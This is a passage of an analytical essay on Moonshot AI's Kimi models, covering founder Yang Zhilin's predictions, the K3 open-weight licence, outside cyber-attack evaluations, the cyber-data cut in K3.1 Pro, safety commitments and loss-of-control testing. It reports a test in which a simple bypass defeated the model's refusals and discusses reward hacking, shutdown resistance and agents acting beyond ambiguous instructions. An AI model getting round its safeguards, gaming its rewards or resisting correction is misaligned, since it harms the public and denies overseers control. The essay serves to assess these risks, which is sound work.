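The forecast about fine-tuning had no deadline, so it could yet come true, but companies were still fine-tuning in 2026. Some of them used Moonshot's own models. AI Proem's August 2025 profile, *Moonshot AI's Founder*, reports that the search company Perplexity planned to fine-tune K2. Cursor, an American maker of programming tools, acknowledged in 2026 that it had developed its newest flagship model from K2.5, according to Li. Yang's argument was mainly about adapting a model to one person, for which a stored history is more practical than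 a separate set of parameters for every user. But a company that wants a model to be better at a whole trade may have millions of examples to learn from, and open weights let it train on them.

Yang's prediction about self-generated data has held up better. He expected that in 2025 and 2026 most of a model's computation would go into data the model had produced itself. He suggested that by 2026 developers might spend ten times as much on generating this data as on training with it. Moonshot has moved a long way in that direction. K3's agents practised in tens of millions of virtual computers, and K3.1 Pro had much more reinforcement learning on top of that. But the number of virtual computers does not show what share of the computation they used, so it remains unproven that most of it went into self-generated data.

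Training also still depends on existing data. K2's initial training used trillions of tokens of text, and the rewriting method that stretched this supply needed reference texts to start from. Tang warned at AGI-Next that developers were running out of reinforcement learning tasks that a computer can check. A computer can check whether a program passes its tests, but a person still has to judge whether a web page looks good. Yang's plan for AI to define its own rewards would address this shortage only if those rewards matched what people want.

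His prediction about user data has held up worst so far. Kimi's large audience did not protect it when DeepSeek released a better model. User data may still become decisive, but the base model mattered more in 2025.

In the Overseas Unicorn interview, Yang estimated that AGI would cost about ten billion dollars (百亿 in the Chinese original). The English translation mistakenly gives hundreds of billions. Moonshot alone has since raised more than $7 billion.

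### Open weights and the K3 licence

In February 2024 Yang told Tencent News that open models were behind closed ones and that he expected them to stay behind. He said outside contributors to an open model often lacked the computing power to test their ideas, while closed companies attracted the talent and the money. He saw little reason for a leading company to give its model away, but thought companies that had fallen behind might release theirs to disrupt the market, since those models were worth nothing to them anyway.

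Yang made a political case for openness in a podcast recorded around the same year. He argued that if AI development went wrong, a few people would control the technology and the risks would grow. Open source would spread control more widely, he said, and personalised open models could help prevent a dystopia. This is AI Proem's condensed version of his argument, so the wording may not be his.

By 2026 Yang was talking more about influence. At AGI-Next he said he hoped Chinese open models would set standards. In March, according to GMT8 Press's *Kimi Yang Zhilin* (2026), he said this was already happening, because chip makers often had to run open models to demonstrate hardware improvements. He also said Moonshot shared its methods to help developers everywhere explore the limits of AI. The releases have made Moonshot better known abroad. Besides Cursor, the internet company Cloudflare built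 a new service on K2.5.

All of this is consistent with what Yang said in 2024 about who benefits from releasing a model. When Moonshot released K3's weights, it ranked the model behind the best from Anthropic and OpenAI, so the company was still a challenger. A stronger test of its commitment to open weights would be whether it releases those of a model that leads the field.

Moonshot also keeps some commercial control through K3's licence. K2's licence was the standard MIT one, which allows almost any use, except that a company had to display the model's name if its product had more than 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue. Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, quotes a new condition for businesses that sell access to models as a service. If such a business and its affiliates take in more than $20 million over any twelve months, it must reach a separate agreement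 with Moonshot before using K3 commercially.

The limit applies to the total revenue of the business and its affiliates, so a large cloud company would need an agreement even if it earned almost nothing from K3. Most other businesses are unaffected. DeepLearning.AI's *Kimi K3 weights are open (with an asterisk)* explains that companies may use the model internally without restriction, build it into their products, or run customer chatbots on it, though the largest must display the model's name.

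The clause makes commercial sense, because a host with cheaper computing could undercut Moonshot's own service. At launch, most of the seven providers offering K3 through OpenRouter, a marketplace for models, charged the same as Moonshot. The licence also weakens the argument about spreading control. Few people can run a model as large as K3 themselves, so most depend on a host, and Moonshot decides which large hosts may offer it. Willison gives the company credit for calling K3 "open weight" rather than "open source".

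### What Yang has said about risk

Yang rarely discusses the dangers of AI in the three translated interviews from 2024. He addresses them most clearly in three short answers near the end of the Tencent News interview. Zhang asked about Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks who has repeatedly warned about AI. Yang replied that Hinton's concern showed great confidence in the technology's future growth, but did not say whether the warnings were justified. Zhang then asked how he would protect humanity if he came to lead the dominant AI company. Yang thought the question premature, and said Moonshot was willing to work with others in society and to put more safety measures in its models. When Zhang asked which outcome of AGI he would least like to see, he named none and said he was rather optimistic.

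His remarks about trust are somewhat relevant to safety, but they apply better to factual mistakes than to harmful behaviour. A model can be accurate and still pursue a goal its developers did not intend. In that case, developers would still need to understand how the model works, even if its error rate were low.

In November 2024 Yang said that achieving AGI would be a great outcome, no matter who did it. That is hard to reconcile with his worry on the podcast that a few people might control AGI.

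Yang gave his fullest statement on risk in the 2025 interview. When asked whether AI would destroy human civilisation, he said he did not think so, but that nobody could say there was no risk and that "we can do a lot of things". The AI Corner's summary lists no specific safeguards. Yang also described AI as a magnifier of civilisation that could shorten the twenty or thirty years a person needs to master a subject. He expected it to take over most creative work eventually, while leaving people experience and love. He said society would need years to adjust and would have to find new ways for people to share in the value that AI creates.

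He also discussed reward hacking, in which a model scores well without doing what its trainers wanted. This is a central problem in alignment, but Yang raised it as a management problem. He said that employees who work only for rewards will game them, while employees given too many instructions stop innovating, and admitted that he had not found the right balance. The same problem would arise in the AI-led research he predicted the following March, because a model that writes its own rewards could write ones that are easy to satisfy.

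At AGI-Next, Yang came closest to making a general argument about risk. He had told Kimi that AGI might lead to a better future but might also threaten humanity, and he read out part of its answer, which he found enlightening. According to the answer, AGI could extend human understanding and help with unsolved problems such as cancer and energy supply, and giving it up would mean giving up the upper bound of human civilisation. Yang also read out its claim that every technological breakthrough carries risks, which people may be able to manage along the way, so fear must not halt progress. He then said he hoped to continue from K4 and K5 to K100 over the next ten to twenty years.

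Kimi's agreement adds little weight to the argument. Earlier in the same speech, Yang said that making a model means creating a worldview, including the values it should pursue. Kimi's answer therefore partly reflects Moonshot's training choices.

The main weakness of the argument is that it leaves out options between continuing and giving up, such as slowing down or agreeing to release stronger models only after they pass certain safety tests. A few years' delay would postpone the benefits without lowering the upper bound of what civilisation can achieve. A catastrophe could lower it permanently, so anyone who cares most about that upper bound has a strong reason to accept some delay.

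Yang could reply that delay also harms people, including those who die of diseases that AI might have helped to cure, and that one company's restraint achieves little if its rivals carry on. These are serious points about how long to wait and who else must agree to wait, but they do not show that setting conditions amounts to giving up. Kimi's answer includes the possibility that people can manage the risks during development, and a safety test before release is one way to do that.

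## What Moonshot does about the dangers of its models

A company that keeps a model on its own servers can change, restrict or withdraw it and see what people use it for. It gives up that control when it publishes the weights. Hadley explains in *Guardrails Under Test* (2026) that anyone with enough computing power can then run the model, alter it and pass it on, and the developer cannot recall it.

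Many safeguards depend on the developer controlling the model. A hosted service can filter requests, but the filter does not come with the downloaded weights. Developers also train models to refuse dangerous requests, but other people can train a downloaded model further until it stops refusing. Leaving a dangerous skill out of the model protects better, because anyone who wants the skill then has to find suitable data and train the model on it.

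Agarwal (2026), in *Kimi K3 Safety Audit*, tested K3 on Moonshot's own service with its filter on, and also ran the published weights on another company's servers with no filter. The unfiltered setup also had the model's reasoning turned off, so a difference between the two would not show the effect of the filter alone.

Few people have the hardware to run K3, but a government or a well-funded criminal group could rent the hardware. Moonshot could use its licence agreements with large hosting companies to require them to monitor for misuse. Such monitoring would not affect attackers who ran the weights themselves.

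### What outside testers found

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) evaluated K2 Thinking, a predecessor of K3, in November 2025 and found it the most capable Chinese model at the time of its release. An independent safety evaluation of K2.5 followed in April 2026.

CAISI and the UK's AI Security Institute then tested K3 together and published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) on 23 July, four days before Moonshot released the weights. In one test, ExploitBench, a model receives a known flaw in the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome and tries to turn it into a working attack. K3 scored 32%, compared with 24% for Z.ai's GLM-5.2, previously the open-weight model with the strongest cyber skills. The top American models averaged 76.2%, according to *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study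 shows* (Shen, 2026).

The ExploitBench score includes credit for partial progress. K3 did not achieve the most serious outcome, running code of the attacker's choice on the target, in any of the 41 tasks. The most capable models did so in an average of 20. With only 41 tasks, K3's true success rate could still be as high as about 7%.

In the other test, the model attacked a simulated company network of about 20 machines. The attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the most capable American models. K3 completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts, while the two most reliable models completed it in six and seven out of ten. UK AISI and CAISI concluded that K3 could attack small, weakly defended company systems by itself if directed to and given initial access to the network.

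Real networks are usually harder to attack than this simulated one, which had no defenders or security tools and did not penalize the model for actions that would have set off alarms. The designers had also made sure that the attack could be completed. Ten attempts are too few to show how reliably the model succeeds, since one success in ten is consistent with a true rate anywhere from under 1% to about 45%. The testers ran only a few cyber tests on K3 because of how it was hosted, and they called the results preliminary.

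K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of this work. The American models had their safeguards switched off so that testers could measure their full ability, but the public versions have them on. The comparison therefore shows only how skilled the models are, and an attacker may get more help from a weaker model that cooperates than from a stronger one that refuses.

The security company Irregular ran K3 on its own machines, as an outsider with the weights would. Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* describes three sets of tests. K3 did well on short technical tasks. It was the first open-weight model Irregular had seen solve any of its multi-stage attack scenarios. It made some progress on the hardest tasks, which involve open-ended research on real targets, but solved none of them.

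At the end of 2025, every publicly evaluated model had scored zero on the multi-stage scenarios. Closed models began solving them in early 2026, and K3, an open-weight model released in July, followed within months. The strongest closed models were still clearly more reliable over long operations. But a lead of a few months gives defenders little time to prepare before similar skills appear in a model that nobody can withdraw.

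### The cyber cut in K3.1 Pro

Moonshot changed its approach with K3.1 Pro in October 2026. The company had noticed that the model got steadily better at finding and exploiting software flaws as it expanded the later stages of training. It traced the improvement to security material in the general training data and security tasks in the reinforcement learning. It removed both and kept the ordinary programming tasks. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) describes this work in detail.

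Maier describes the hacking ability as an unintended result of training on broad coding data. That seems too generous, because the reinforcement learning included security tasks. Moonshot may have meant those tasks for defensive work, but finding flaws takes much the same skill whether the aim is to fix them or exploit them.

The company then measured the effect with an internal test based on recently disclosed flaws in widely used software such as the Linux kernel. A version trained without the removal solved 90.5% of the tasks within three attempts, and the released model solved 81.0%. Moonshot said it aimed not to release open weights that would extend the "absolute frontier of cyber capability", a statement that China Daily and other outlets quoted.

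Maier welcomes the with-and-without comparison, which developers rarely publish, but calls the reduction modest. The share of tasks the model failed doubled, from 9.5% to 19%. But if all tasks were equally hard and attempts were independent, the success rate per attempt would have fallen only from about 54% to 43%, and an attacker could make up for that with one or two more attempts. This calculation is only a rough guide, because real tasks vary in difficulty and some may now be beyond the model no matter how many attempts it gets.

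The two percentages are also consistent with a test of only 21 tasks, where solving 19 gives 90.5% and solving 17 gives 81.0%, so the whole reduction could amount to two tasks. A test with 200 tasks could produce the same figures, and the difference would then be much stronger evidence of a real reduction.

Outsiders can't easily settle this, because the test is internal. They have been able to run the released model on public benchmarks since 4 November, but the comparison also requires the version that kept the security data. Publishing that version would defeat the purpose of removing the data. Moonshot could instead give a government institute private access to both versions, along with the test.

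Another criticism is that other people could restore the lost ability with further training. This is probably easier with K3.1 Pro than with a model trained from scratch without security data, because K3.1 Pro was built by training K3 further and inherits whatever K3 had learned. The released model already solves most of the tasks, so there is not much to restore. Training a model of this size is too expensive for most amateurs, but a state that wanted a hacking model could probably afford it. A search found no outside experiments on restoring the ability in K3.1 Pro.

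Moonshot's main defence is that K3.1 Pro remains behind closed models that have been public for at least three months. According to Maier, the company also argues that such capabilities should spread gradually and that open models help defenders. *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model* (2026) reported the company's example, that more organisations could now inspect older software themselves when it rarely receives a security review.

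This argument has some merit. If closed models can already find a flaw, defenders with access to those models have had a chance to find it first. Many organisations also cannot send their code to a foreign company's servers, and an open model lets them check it on their own machines. But organisations often take a long time to install security updates, and Moonshot's test used recently disclosed flaws, which are most dangerous after disclosure, while many systems are still unprotected.

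The comparison with closed models also leaves out their safeguards. An attacker using a closed model has to get past its filters and risks losing the account, while a downloaded model has no such protection. K3.1 Pro could therefore increase the help attackers can get, even if it is no more skilled than the best closed model. The standard also sets no fixed limit, so it allows open models to improve as closed ones do. Maier notes that K3.1 Pro is substantially better at this work than K3, even after the cut.

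In the week before the launch, China released draft export controls for public comment. They would ban the export of AI technology for generating malware and restrict AI tools for discovering software flaws. The draft alone is unlikely to have caused the cut, since Moonshot must have changed the training data earlier, though companies sometimes know what regulators are planning. If the final rules treat publishing weights as an export, Moonshot may have to remove much more than it did for K3.1 Pro.

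One outside safety test of K3.1 Pro, by the AI safety organisation FAR.AI, has appeared since the weights came out. *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards* (Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine, 2026) reports that the model complied with only 0.3% of direct requests for help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks, but that a simple bypass raised this to as much as 99.4%. The test measured whether the model would help, so it does not check Moonshot's 81.0% figure for how well the model can carry out an attack. It does suggest that the model's refusals add little protection against someone determined to misuse it. The test also covered chemical and biological weapons, for which a search found no comparable removal of training data by Moonshot.

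### Safety policies and commitments

Several AI companies publish safety frameworks that set out which abilities would make a model too dangerous to release without stronger protection. A search up to early December 2026 found no such framework from Moonshot. The stated aim for K3.1 Pro serves part of the same purpose for one risk, but it does not define the frontier precisely, specify the tests for whether a model has crossed it, or identify who would decide.

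The best-known international promise to write a framework is the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), made in May 2024. Of its 16 original signatories, Zhipu was the only Chinese company that built leading models. MLex (2025) reported in February 2025 that Nvidia, Magic AI and the Chinese companies MiniMax and 01.AI were joining. Moonshot was not named in either group.

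Chinese companies made similar promises in December 2024. The China AI Industry Alliance's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments* (2024) ask each signatory to put a named leader in charge of safety, have specialists try to break its models before release, and tell the public about the models' limits and risks. They also call for "appropriate safety measures for open-source initiatives", which would apply to Moonshot. The first 17 signatories included Moonshot's rivals DeepSeek, Zhipu and MiniMax, and three of its investors, Alibaba, Tencent and China Mobile. Moonshot was not on that list, and a search found no record that it signed later.

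IT之家's *《中国人工智能安全承诺框架》发布* (2025) reported that the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a state think tank, and several partners released an expanded version of the AI safety commitments in July 2025, adding promises about international cooperation and the risks of the most advanced models. CAICT said it would work with the signatories on disclosure and testing to put the promises into practice.

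*DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises* (Singer, 2025) compares the Chinese and Seoul commitments. Both call for testing for severe threats and openness about what models can do. The Seoul text focuses on red lines, while the Chinese one covers data security and infrastructure more. Singer adds that CAICT belongs to the industry ministry and that an earlier pledge from the same alliance led to rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes. Moonshot may therefore eventually have to meet similar requirements, whether or not it signs.

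AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* reported that none of the Chinese signatories of the Seoul commitments had fulfilled them, and that compliance elsewhere was patchy. Moonshot gave outsiders more concrete information about one danger by publishing the results of its cyber cut than it would have by signing. But a public commitment would give them something to hold the company to when a safety measure became expensive.

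It is also unclear who at Moonshot would be responsible for keeping such a commitment. A search found nobody publicly put in charge of safety. The company may well have a safety team, since someone designed and ran the cyber test. But without a named person or a published process, outsiders can't tell whether such a team could delay a release.

### Tests for loss of control

Loss of control means that people can no longer correct or stop an AI system. A search found no published test by Moonshot for this, such as one of whether Kimi would resist being shut down or behave differently when given signs that nobody is watching.

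The company does publish some measures of reliability. Maier reports that on an internal test for made-up statements, the share of wrong claims fell from 23.4% for K3 to 8.3% for K3.1 Pro. Moonshot warned that the questions were deliberately difficult, so these are not everyday error rates. The improvement matters to users, but it doesn't show whether people could correct or stop the model.

Moonshot admitted at K3's launch that the model tends to make unexpected decisions when instructions are ambiguous, which comes closer to the problem. This isn't evidence that K3 has aims of its own, but an agent that fills gaps in its instructions can still do damage if it has access to important files or accounts. Moonshot could measure how often K3 makes such decisions and report whether K3.1 Pro makes fewer.

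Outsiders have done some of this work. Agarwal's audit covered misalignment, honesty and whether K3 could tell it was being tested. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a technical report on a model family unrelated to Kimi K2 despite its name, used K3 as a reference model in 311 agent tasks. The tasks include harmful requests, instructions hidden in material the agent reads, and pressure over several rounds. They mainly test whether people can misuse or hijack an agent, rather than whether it would evade correction.

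Tests for loss of control will matter more if AI takes over more of Moonshot's research, as Yang expects. An early version of K3 already helped build the final one. Outside testers can examine a finished model once they have its weights, but they can't see what an earlier version did inside the company during training. Only Moonshot can check that or let outsiders check it. Another Chinese laboratory already publishes its approach to such risks. According to AI Frontiers, the state-backed Shanghai AI Lab worked with the organisation Concordia AI on a detailed framework for monitoring and managing the risks of advanced models, and published results from its own risk evaluations.
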